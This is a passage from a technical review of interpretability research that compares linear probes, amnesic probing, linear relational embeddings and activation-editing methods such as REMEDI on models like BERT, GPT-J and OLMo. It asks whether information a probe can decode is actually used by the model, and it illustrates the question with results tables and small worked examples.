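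For Paris, the obvious confounder is language. Most French cities are French-speaking, so a probe that detected the language would classify most of them correctly. Testing it on Montreal and Geneva would reveal the problem, because it would place both in France.

### Later layers ignore the information

Even if a probe detects the right concept, the rest of the model may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the objects' hidden states, but patching those states no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the objects' states changed the prediction even though probes could recover little about the count.

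A probe's accuracy may also fail to show which layer matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, but edits had their largest effect at layer 5.

A single layer can contain both used and unused information about the same concept. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The features most closely aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those most important to the model. Switching off features important to both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe-only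 features did change the probe's own output, much like l in the toy model.

The way researchers fit probes may be part of the explanation. If directions are uncorrelated, ordinary least squares gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the concept divided by its variance. Suppose a model uses direction u, which has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the concept, but doesn't use direction v, which has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 in the sample. The weights are then 0.8 for u and 10 for v. The probe still decodes well because v typically varies by only 0.01, which changes the score by 0.1. But the probe's direction points almost entirely along v, so an edit along it would barely change the activation along u.

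Ridge regression penalises large weights by adding a constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become 0.73 for u and 0.01 for v, so the direction now points along u. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) develops the general version of this argument and compares probes with distributed alignment search, which chooses a direction by the effects of editing along it. The directions found by this search closely matched those of the ridge probes. Some edits may therefore fail because the probe was poorly fitted, and a better fit can fix them without changing the concept or the model.

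### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure directly whether a model uses a concept. They reasoned that if it does, removing the concept from the hidden states should make the model's predictions worse. They tested this on BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words.

Their removal procedure begins with a linear probe for the concept. They delete from every hidden state whatever this probe responds to. For a single direction w of length one, this means replacing h with

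h − (wᵀh)w.

The first probe can no longer detect the concept, but a new one often can, using other directions. The researchers therefore train another probe, delete its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's word-prediction layer then predicts words from the remaining representation.

Two controls help explain a drop in accuracy after deleting a concept. One deletes the same number of random directions instead. The other retrains the prediction layer with the correct label for the deleted concept as an added input. If accuracy then recovers, the loss of that concept is enough to explain the drop.

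The results below are for BERT's final hidden states when the input includes the word BERT has to predict. Without any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
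| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly matter to BERT's predictions, since deleting them did far more damage than deleting random directions. The dependency result is weak because the deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and random deletion was nearly as harmful. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but deleting them didn't hurt the predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used this information in earlier layers.

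When they masked the words, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy. It fell from 57.7% to 56.9% when they deleted phrase starts and to 56.2% when they deleted phrase ends, while random deletion lowered it by less than half a point. Phrase boundaries may therefore have a small effect on predictions in that setting, and whether a concept counts as used depends partly on the task.

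Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a concept's probe accuracy and how much deleting the concept harmed the model's predictions. They tested only six concepts, too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so the phrase-boundary result is more persuasive.

Repeated deletion can also destroy information unrelated to the concept. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes all linearly decodable information about a concept in a single step. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT this way had little effect on predictions until layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11, whereas probes for parts of speech do best in earlier layers. This less destructive method thus supports the original conclusion that a concept can matter most in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode.

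### Three measurements of the same request

If changing a hidden state affects the final answer, the state might contain the answer itself or something that helps later layers find it. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *From Parameters to Answers* by measuring whether information can be read from the hidden state, whether changing it affects the answer, and whether changing it affects how later layers represent the fact. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, and questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?"

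They tested information about which country the question is about. For a pair such as Kenya and China, they recorded the hidden state at the last input token of each country's question and took the difference. Some of this difference reflects the answers, Africa and Asia, so they removed the part that lay in a two-dimensional space for continents, which they had fitted on six countries. They also removed a direction associated with choosing between items in a list. They scaled the remainder to length one and called it r.

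They then asked the questions in two new wordings. If h is the hidden state for one country and b is the midpoint between the states for the two countries, the position of h along r is

α = rᵀ(h − b).

The deletion edit replaces h with h − αr, which puts the state halfway between the two countries along r. The reversal edit subtracts 2αr instead, which puts the state on the other country's side.

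- For readability, they counted how often the sign of α identified the right country.
- For the answer, they measured how much the edit reduced the log probability of the correct continent relative to the other country's continent.
- For the later fact, they measured how much the edit reduced the layer-36 state's closeness to the correct continent relative to the other one.

They adjusted each of the two effects by subtracting the largest average effect among eight random edits of the same length. They used a few screening questions to choose layer 32 for the edit, then tested 24 new pairs of countries with 96 questions.

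The sign of α was right for every question at every layer, but deletion and reversal reliably affected the answer only at layers 28 to 36.

| Edit at layer 32 | Outcome | Effect beyond random edits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Answer | 2.42 | 1.72 to 2.98 |
| Reversal | Answer | 7.20 | 5.42 to 8.63 |
| Deletion | Later fact | 1,103 | −62 to 2,134 |
| Reversal | Later fact | 6,271 | 3,408 to 8,771 |

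The answer and fact scores have different units, so their sizes are not comparable. Reversal clearly affected both outcomes. The interval for deletion's effect on the later fact includes zero, and still did after Wei and colleagues added eight more random edits. They conclude that moving the state along r can steer the later fact, but that they have not shown that the fact depends on this information in an ordinary run. The effects on the answer were rarely large enough to change it. The model still preferred the correct continent on all 96 questions after deletion, and switched on 15 after reversal. Replacing the entire hidden state with the other country's switched the model's preference on all 96.

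At least two things besides the model not using the information could explain why edits in early layers had no effect. First, whether the information can be decoded depends only on the sign of α, not its size. α averaged 0.9% of the hidden state's length over layers 1 to 12, compared with 10.1% at layer 28, so deleting it early changes the hidden state very little. Second, the edit changes only the last token, so later layers can still use attention to get the country from the token "Kenya".

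A second task gave a stronger example of information that could be decoded but had no detectable use. The prompt listed two countries and asked for the continent of the first or the second. Wei and colleagues fitted one direction to distinguish "first" from "second" across all pairs. In Qwen's last layers, this direction still separated the two requests, but deleting it did less damage than the worst random edit (an effect of −0.20, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.16). Deleting a direction built separately for each pair had an effect of 3.09 (2.46 to 3.62). Testing only the shared direction might therefore have suggested that the model no longer used the request. However, the pair-specific edit was also about five times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the direction rather than the size of the edit.

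### Prediction without control

Steering with similar probes can have very different effects in different models. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 500 stories each and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next, including social events such as a change in the relationship between two characters. Probes on Gemma 4 31B were the most accurate overall, but steering Gemma along its social direction failed in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. At higher strengths, steering either toward or away from social events reduced their share, and much of the text degenerated.

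The same procedure worked in OLMo 3.1 32B. At the second-highest strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 17.1 percentage points (12.5 to 21.9), and steering away lowered it by 24.4 points (19.8 to 28.9). Random steering did not produce this pattern. Other kinds of events changed too, so the effect was not specific to social ones. Jung and colleagues note that the models might differ in how they use the information, or Gemma might have needed a different layer or method of steering.

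They also compared the probes with predictors trained only on embeddings of the text, to check whether the probes found anything beyond what the story so far implied. The probes were better at predicting the next event. For later events, they were better than guessing but not reliably better than the text-based predictors. A probe that predicts an event several steps ahead may therefore be detecting the current state of the plot rather than a plan.

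Decodability and behaviour can also diverge during training. Wang and colleagues followed two Pythia models through 19 checkpoints. In the smaller model, the decodability of singular and plural verbs rose fastest around training step 300, but accuracy on a separate test of verb agreement rose fastest around step 1,400. Both models' predictions came close to word frequencies at first, at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies, but word frequency remained highly decodable.

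They also measured how sensitive the models' prediction error was to small changes in the space a probe had found for each concept, compared with changes in the space for a control task. For several concepts, this sensitivity peaked and fell while decodability stayed high. Wang and colleagues warn against citing this sensitivity as evidence that a model uses a concept, so it is not a substitute for an edit.

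### What a well-controlled probe establishes

A decoding result can still show that the hidden states at a layer contain a concept in an accessible form, provided the probe is simple, works on new examples, beats its control task and doesn't depend on an obvious correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for one such correlate, the position of a hidden state. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help when patched into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the experimenters shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

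A successful probe shows what information is available for later layers to use. Elazar and colleagues probe first because a model cannot use information that is absent. But a failed probe is weaker evidence of absence, because a linear probe can miss a concept that is represented nonlinearly. In the counting models, states with little decodable information still influenced the answer.

Decoding also helps explain what an edit did. When Wei and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state for Kenya with the one for China, the answer changed, but the swap replaced everything in the state, including the country and the continent. They needed separate measures of the request and the continent to describe the edit's effect more specifically. Probes can also suggest where to edit. In Chameleon-7B, a probe along a single direction was informative at layers 0 to 15, which included the layer with the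 largest effect. Researchers can run some decoders backwards to compute an edit, although classifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in edit success rate.

For some purposes, decodability is the right thing to measure. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model represents that it is being tested needs an accurate, well-controlled probe and does not have to make an edit.

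## Testing a relation decoder by running it backwards

A probe can decode France from the hidden state at "Paris", but the experimenter still has to work out how to change that state so that it encodes Germany. A linear relational embedding uses one map for both tasks. The map predicts the model's answer from the subject's hidden state, and running it backwards gives the change to that state that should produce a different answer. Representing relations as linear maps dates from 2000, and *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) used the idea to test how language models recall facts.

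### One map from subject to object

Let s be the hidden state at "Paris" after an early or middle layer, and let o be the hidden state at "of" after the last layer. The unembedding matrix converts o into "France". Let F be the combined effect of the many attention and MLP layers between s and o, so that o = F(s).

F is not linear, but close to any one point it behaves almost as if it were. Its slope there is the Jacobian J, a matrix whose entries record how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Around a known subject s₀, such as Madrid,

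F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀).

This is a matrix times s plus a constant. It should be accurate for states close to Madrid's, and the method assumes that a similar matrix and constant work for every other city. Hernandez and colleagues calculate both for eight subjects of the same relation, each time putting the other seven facts in the prompt as examples. The averages are W and b, and the decoder is

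o ≈ βWs + b.

This decoder's parameters are calculated from the model's own derivatives rather than trained, so it can't memorise a list of cities and countries as a flexible probe can.

The factor β corrects for W underestimating how much the model's output changes with the subject's state. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues tracked the model's output along the path from one subject's state to another's, and the output changed between 2.5 and 4.3 times as much as W predicted. They link this to layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states and so discards information about their length. They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J, their main model.

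The decoder's score, called faithfulness in the paper and prediction match here, is how often its top token equals the model's own next token. With β at 0, the decoder ignores the subject and gives the same output for every city, yet it still matched GPT-J's prediction 17% of the time on average. The average rose to 43% with β at 1 and 59% with β at 2.25.

Simpler decoders did worse, including a linear regression trained on eight examples, a constant shift with no matrix, and the logit lens. As the usual account of recall predicts, the same kind of map also did worse when applied to the subject's starting vector, before any layer had processed it.

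### Inverting the map

Suppose we want the model to answer "Germany" for Paris. Take a second city, Berlin, with subject state s′ and final state o′. If the map holds for both cities, then

o′ − o = (βWs′ + b) − (βWs + b) = βW(s′ − s),

and solving for the difference between the subject states gives

s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Hernandez and colleagues make two changes to this formula. They drop the factor 1/β, because larger edits worked better, and they replace the inverse with a low-rank pseudoinverse, W†. The edit is then

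Δs = W†(o′ − o).

The experimenter adds Δs to the state at "Paris" and runs the remaining layers. In GPT-J, omitting the factor 1/β makes the edit 2.25 times as large as the decoder implies, so a successful edit is better evidence that its direction is right than that its size is right.

A small example shows why the full inverse is a poor choice. Let W = diag(2, 0.01), which doubles the first entry of a state and shrinks the second to a hundredth of its size, and let the desired change be o′ − o = (2, 0.1). The full inverse divides the first entry by 2 and the second by 0.01, so it moves the state by (1, 10). W turns this shift into exactly (2, 0.1), but almost all of the movement is along the second direction, which produces only a small part of the desired change. If noise had made the second entry of o′ − o 0.2 instead of 0.1, the shift would have been (1, 20).

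The rank-one pseudoinverse inverts only the larger factor, so it moves the state by (1, 0), which W maps to (2, 0). This misses the target by 0.1 but keeps the state much closer to its starting point, where the linear approximation is more likely to hold.

For a general matrix, the singular value decomposition W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … gives

W† = v₁u₁ᵀ/σ₁ + v₂u₂ᵀ/σ₂ + … + v_ρu_ρᵀ/σ_ρ,

where ρ is the number of terms kept. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, and the chosen ranks ranged from 17 to 243. Edits became more successful as the rank rose to about 256 and less successful after that, while prediction match stayed level. The small singular values therefore did little for decoding but could spoil an edit.

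### Results for 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues assembled more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations, of which 26 are factual and the rest concern common sense, word forms and stereotypes. They used only facts that the model completed correctly, which for GPT-J left 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples. They repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of examples.

An edit succeeded if the first token of the counterfactual object became the model's top prediction. This is stricter than the rewrite score for weight edits, which only requires the new answer to become more likely than the old one. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on these maps, uses both standards, reporting a "soft" edit success rate and a "hard" one that requires the new answer to rank first.

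Scoring the first token works for "Germany" but not for every relation. Only about 54% of the universities in the dataset have a first token of their own, because so many names begin with "University". In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in OLMo 3 7B, a recent open model. Two relations about years had a perfect prediction match, but only because the decoder and the model both produced a space before the year. Correcting the prompt lowered the scores to 74% and 79%.

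Hernandez and colleagues compared their edit with three other ways of replacing the state at "Paris".

- They substituted the target subject's state, s′. If the map were exact, the edited state would be close to s′ anyway, so this serves as an upper bound.
- They inserted the object's state, o′, which is the final state from the Berlin prompt.
- They inserted the object's output embedding, which is the row of the unembedding matrix for "Germany".

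If the edit worked simply by writing the answer into the subject's position, the two insertions should work just as well. For the relations that Hernandez and colleagues plotted layer by layer, the edit's success rate rose and fell with the upper bound and differed from the success rates of both insertions. They take this as causal evidence that the map approximates what the model does.

None of the three is a random control. This matters little for countries, since a random shift would rarely make "Germany" the top prediction. It matters more for relations in the dataset that have only two possible objects, such as the gender associated with an occupation, where the edit succeeded 100% of the time. There, an edit that merely disrupts the first answer might often produce the second.

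Averaged over relations, edits in GPT-J succeeded 81% of the time. A selection of the results shows how much relations differ.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Prediction match | Edit success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| City's country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Food's country of origin | 26 | 51% | 97% |
| Person's university | 69 | 64% | 91% |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
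| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Relations that the map decodes well tend to be ones it can also edit. Across relations, prediction match and edit success had a correlation of 0.84, and the correlations were almost the same for GPT-2 XL (0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.83).

The correlation of 0.84 depends on how Hernandez and colleagues chose their settings. For each relation, they picked the layer and rank with the best edit success, which mildly fits the edit to its outcome. When they instead picked the settings with the best prediction match, the correlation fell to 0.74. They also chose β to maximise the agreement between the two scores. With β at 1, the correlation was 0.58, so 0.84 is close to the highest the method can produce.

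They suggest that the agreement is weaker because an edit changes the state at "Paris" only from one layer onwards, and later tokens may already have taken information about Paris from earlier layers. The deeper the edit, the more of this information it leaves unchanged. A decoder doesn't have this problem, so it can still work at layers where edits have begun to fail. Choosing settings by how well the decoder's predictions match the model's can therefore select a layer that is too late for editing.

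### Why edits succeed more often than the decoder does

Of the 46 relations with scores for GPT-J, 44 had a higher edit success rate than prediction match. The edit is derived from the decoder, but it can succeed more often because it requires less of the decoder to be correct.

Suppose s and o are single numbers, F(s) = 2s, and the model answers "France" when o is positive and "Germany" when it is negative. Paris has s = 1 and Berlin has s = −1. Suppose also that the estimated map is 2s + 3, which has the correct slope but the wrong constant.

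| City | Model's output | Decoder's output | Model's output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 (France) | 5 (France) | −2 (Germany) |
| Berlin | −2 (Germany) | 1 (France) | 2 (France) |

The decoder gives France for both cities, so its prediction match is 50%. Both edits succeed because the constant cancels when we subtract one output from the other. The edit also takes o and o′ from real runs of the model, while the decoder has to predict the output.

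The model's remaining layers also help the edit succeed. They process the edited state nonlinearly, and an approximate shift towards the German cities may be enough for them to produce "Germany". The decoder replaces those layers, so nothing corrects its errors.

Some of the gap also comes from the choice of settings. The map from a city to its country was taken after layer 2 of GPT-J because edits worked best there, and its prediction match was 44%. Rohweder and colleagues chose their settings for prediction match in OLMo 3 7B, and their map for the same relation reached 89%. The models differ, but the 44% probably understates how well a linear map can decode the relation.

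Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a linear approximation can support a successful edit even when it fails to capture the model's full computation. In the clearest example, the CEO relation, edits succeeded five times as often as the decoder agreed with the model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the decoder's output was correct. It supports W, or at least the directions that W† keeps, but provides almost no evidence about b.

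Prediction match can also make a decoder look better than it is. Merullo and colleagues prefer edit success as a measure because a decoder can easily match a model that predicts the same token for most subjects, as early training checkpoints do.

### Relations that resist a linear map

GPT-J named the right CEO for dozens of companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of its predictions about CEOs. Changing the layer or the examples did not help. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names to encode linearly at one layer, so the model recalls these facts through a more complicated process, possibly over several layers.

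The pattern also appears in newer models. In OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a prediction match of 88% for capitals, 7% for both fathers and mothers, and 5% for CEOs. Each subject has its own object in the capitals relation too, so that alone can't explain the low matches for the others. But the dataset has only 24 capitals, compared with hundreds of CEOs and parents.

Merullo and colleagues found that edit success also depends on the training data. They counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the text used to train the OLMo models, and this count had a correlation of 0.82 with edit success. Edits nearly always worked once the average count for a relation passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J, or 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The thresholds held at every stage of training, so success depended on how often the model had seen the facts rather than how far its training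 had progressed.

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a linear map works when the subject alone evokes the answer, whatever relation is being asked about. To test this, they put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for" and ranked the vocabulary with a Jacobian-based lens. The lens had no information about the relation, but the rank it gave the model's eventual answer predicted how well the map worked, with a correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations. These predictions were too high for fathers, mothers and CEOs, which are again the relations with hundreds of possible answers.

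These explanations are compatible, and all the evidence for them is correlational. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars when shown five examples, but edits succeeded for only 44%. The model has some way of recalling these facts that the map doesn't capture, so an edit may fail because of the map. The upper bound, found by substituting another star's whole state, helps to check this. If that substitution changes the answer and the linear edit does not, the state influences the answer and the map has missed the part that carries the constellation.

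### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also used the forward map to inspect what hidden states contain when the model answers a prompt incorrectly. Their attribute lens applies the map for one relation to any hidden state h and converts the result into tokens with the unembedding matrix. The attribute lens for capitals produces candidate capitals even if the text is about something else, whereas the logit lens produces candidates for the next word.

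They tested the lens on two sets of 11,891 prompts that lead GPT-J to give a false answer where it would otherwise give the true one. In the repetition-distracted prompts, a false statement such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" appears twice, and the model has to complete it a third time. The instruction-distracted prompts give the false statement once and then ask the model to repeat it exactly. They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which is England in this example.

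| Prompt | True answer ranked first | True answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, model's own prediction | 2% | 41% |
| Repetition, attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction, model's own prediction | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction, attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

In the repetition prompts, the lens ranked the true fact first in 54% of cases and the model in 2%. London could often be decoded at "England" even when the model answered "Oslo", an answer that attention presumably copied from the earlier sentences. In a plain prompt, editing the subject's state usually changes the capital the model names, so whether a decoded fact determines the answer depends on the prompt.

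A fact may affect the model's output even when it doesn't decide the answer. The model ranked the true answer first in only 2% of repetition prompts, but first or second in 33%, so some information about the true capital was reaching the output even when it ranked below the repeated falsehood. The lens can't show whether that information came from the state it decoded at "England". An experimenter could test this by changing the capital encoded there from London to Madrid in the distracted prompt, then checking whether Madrid replaces London as the runner-up to Oslo.

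It is also risky to describe the lens as revealing what the model knows, because a linear map returns an output for any state, including one for a subject that does not exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions about invented subjects, such as which country a landmark called Tedoso Hall is in. One model answered the United States. Across 15 relations, the models were more likely to make up an answer instead of declining when a linear map fitted the relation well, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

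Lu and colleagues suspect that a linear relation makes it easy for the model to produce a plausible object for any subject, though they stress that they have not tested this with interventions. If they are right, the lens could also produce a plausible object for any subject. Applying it to invented subjects would show how often it gives a confident answer when there is no fact to find.

### Coarse properties instead of distinct relations

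Each map carries the name of the relation it was estimated from, such as "city in country". A successful edit seems to confirm that the model uses that relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference, give reason to doubt the name. They applied the decoder for each relation to the subjects of every other relation and counted how often it produced the right object. (They also call this score faithfulness, but they compare the decoder with the true answer instead of the model's.)

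If each decoder captured one relation, it should fail on the others. Most decoders did fail on the others in the original set of 47 relations, which overlap little in meaning, but several pairs scored above 0.7. Christ and colleagues then built a larger set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps, and the decoders fell into groups. Decoders that produce countries worked on each other's subjects, whether landmarks, cities or languages, and so did decoders that produce antonyms, for both nouns and adjectives. Similar groups appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract coarse properties, such as the country associated with something, rather than encoding distinct relations.

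The maps were also highly redundant. The 47 matrices for GPT-J take about 788 million numbers when stored separately. Christ and colleagues trained one structure with fewer than a million numbers to generate all the decoders, and it was more accurate than the matrices estimated from eight examples. The structure could also generate decoders for relations left out of its training, but only when the training set contained a nearly interchangeable relation. The exception was arithmetic. After training on relations such as "plus 6", the structure produced decoders for unseen additions and subtractions that averaged 96% accuracy.

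Some of the overlap has more mundane explanations. The decoder for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "largest" and "large" start with the same letter. Three gender relations shared decoders with scores of about 0.65, which isn't impressive when there are only two possible answers. Christ and colleagues also chose many of the new relations because they expected them to overlap, though the results did not always match their expectations. The age relations had nothing in common, and the gender relations split into two groups, one for roles and one for names.

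Experiments by Rohweder and colleagues help explain how decoders can share so much and still give different answers. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and built one decoder for the capital and another for the largest city. Then they combined the W of one decoder with the b of the other. They did the same for the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes.

| Relation (from b) | Subjects | Correct with its own W | Correct with the other relation's W | Correct with b alone |
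|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The decoder for capitals named just as many capitals when its W was replaced with the one for largest cities. W seems to bring up cities connected with the country, and b to shift the choice towards the capital. The two matrices are not completely generic, since a W from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The constant b does not play this role for every relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for word forms, a map without a constant does nearly as well in GPT-J and Llama-7B.

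Because b cancels out of the edit, inversion never tests the part of the decoder that distinguishes capitals from largest cities in the country example. The relation still affects the edit through o and o′, which come from prompts about capitals, but that information comes from the model's own runs, not from the decoder. A successful edit can therefore confirm that the model uses what W picks out at "Canada" without confirming that W stands for "capital of".

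Neither Christ and colleagues nor Rohweder and colleagues ran the inverted edit, so it is unknown how far the maps are interchangeable for editing. This would be easy to test. To move Paris to Germany, an experimenter could compute Δs with the map for cities, then with the maps for landmarks and foods, and scale all three edits to the same length. If all three worked equally well, the result would support a general association between Paris and a country, and the label "city in country" would be too specific.

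The edit might also change more than the country. The target o′ comes from another subject, and Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited state as an approximation of that subject's state. In one of their examples, the edited model gave "walked" as the past tense of "close". The edit had probably made the model treat "close" as "walk", rather than changing only what it believed about the past tense of "close". Similarly, an edit that moves Paris to Germany using a target from Berlin could make the model treat Paris as Berlin. The model would answer "Germany" and "German" whether the edit had changed only the country or the whole city. A question about the city's river could distinguish the two, since the model would still answer "the Seine" if only the country had changed.

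## Comparing interpretation methods by the edits they allow

Relation maps, probes and lenses are hard to compare as decoders because they produce different kinds of output. But each can supply a direction in the space of hidden states, so an experimenter can compare them by editing along each direction and counting how often the model's answer changes as predicted. The ranking depends on what counts as a success and how strong each method's edits may be.

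### Linear relational concepts

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used inverted relation maps to find concept directions. For them, a concept is a relation together with an object, such as "located in country: France". They estimate W and b for the relation, as in the original inversion test, then map the object's state back to the subject's position. The direction for France is the average of

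W†(o − b)

over the training prompts with the answer "France", scaled to length one. They take o from layer 21 of Llama 2 7B instead of the last layer, and average it over all the object's tokens, so two names that begin with the same token can still have different directions.

The directions serve as both a classifier and an editor. To classify Paris, Chanin and colleagues take the dot product of its hidden state with each country's direction and choose the largest. To move Paris to Germany, they replace the state h at its last token, at every layer, with

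h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, so β sets the size of the edit relative to the state. They tried values of β from 0 to 1 and settled on 0.075 for Llama 2 and 0.05 for GPT-J. Because they edit every layer, later tokens can't pick up the old country from an unedited state, as they could in the single-layer inversion test.

An edit succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". Chanin and colleagues compared their directions with those of a standard classifier, the linear support vector machine (SVM), and with the average hidden state for each object. They used the same dataset of relations but excluded relations in which each subject has its own object, such as capitals, because these leave no unseen subjects to test.

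| Method | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 edit success | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concepts | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Same, with last layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaged states | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The last two rows show that accuracy is a poor guide to edit success. In Llama 2, averaging is only 3 percentage points less accurate than the SVM, but its edits succeed 14 points less often. In GPT-J, the gaps are 2 and 20 points. In the first two rows, using the last layer and first token lowers accuracy by 7 points in Llama 2 but leaves edit success unchanged.

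When Chanin and colleagues pooled all the GPT-J examples instead of weighting relations equally, their method and the SVM were about equally accurate, and the SVM was more accurate in two of five random splits of the data. But edits using their method succeeded 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% for the SVM.

Part of the problem with averaging may be that its edits are too small. The average states for French and German cities both include whatever all cities have in common, which makes them similar. If their cosine similarity were 0.95, the difference between them, after scaling each to length one, would have a length of √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, compared with 1.41 for two directions at right angles. The same β would then produce an edit less than a quarter as large. Chanin and colleagues give one β per model, not one per method, so a comparison at equal edit lengths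 would be fairer to the averages.

They also found that editing and classification work best at different layers. In Llama 2, directions from earlier layers gave more successful edits, while classification accuracy kept rising until layer 19. They suggest that in early layers the MLPs have not yet added the relevant information to the subject's state, which limits a classifier but not an edit.

For reasons that remain unexplained, a map estimated from a single prompt worked far better when the prompt's object differed from the concept. For example, a direction for France would come out better from a prompt about a Chinese city than from one about a French city. Accuracy was 0.69 and edit success was 0.70 with a different object, while both were 0.31 with the same one.

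### What counts as a successful edit

Chanin and colleagues' criterion is easier to meet than the original inversion test's, which requires the new answer to become the model's top prediction. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities for "Paris is located in the country of" as follows.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| France | 60% | 1% |
| Germany | 2% | 3% |
| the | 5% | 40% |

"Germany" is now more likely than "France", so the edit counts as a success by the easier criterion, but the model would answer "the". Nearly all of the change comes from "France" becoming less likely. An edit that erased the model's information about Paris could have the same effect, because without that information the new country would sometimes be more likely than the old one by chance.

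A random control would show how often damage alone favours the new answer, but Chanin and colleagues compared their method only with other concept directions. The averages' score of 0.55 could reflect moderate control over the answer, or damage that happens to favour the new answer about half the time. The differences between methods are more informative than the scores, although a method could also score higher by doing more damage.

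The scores are not comparable with those from the inversion test either, because that test used a stricter criterion, a single-layer edit and a different selection of relations.

### One vector as editor and probe

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, took a different approach, training an editor and then using its vectors as a probe. Their method, REMEDI, starts from a description of an attribute, such as "plays the oboe". It averages the model's hidden states for the description to get a vector a, and adds

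d = Wa + b

to the state at the subject, for example "John". Training adjusts W and b until the edited model gives a fitting continuation. After "John went to work at", this might be "the concert hall". Two further terms in the training objective lower the probability of the old answer and discourage changes to the model's predictions between the subject and the answer.

REMEDI was trained for GPT-J on 5,000 facts from CounterFact and tested on 5,000 others. It made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the new fact was stated in the prompt instead. REMEDI also scored 100% on neighbouring subjects, but only because it is designed to change just the hidden state of the named subject. The neighbourhood score is therefore a useful check on weight edits but almost uninformative for an activation edit like this one.

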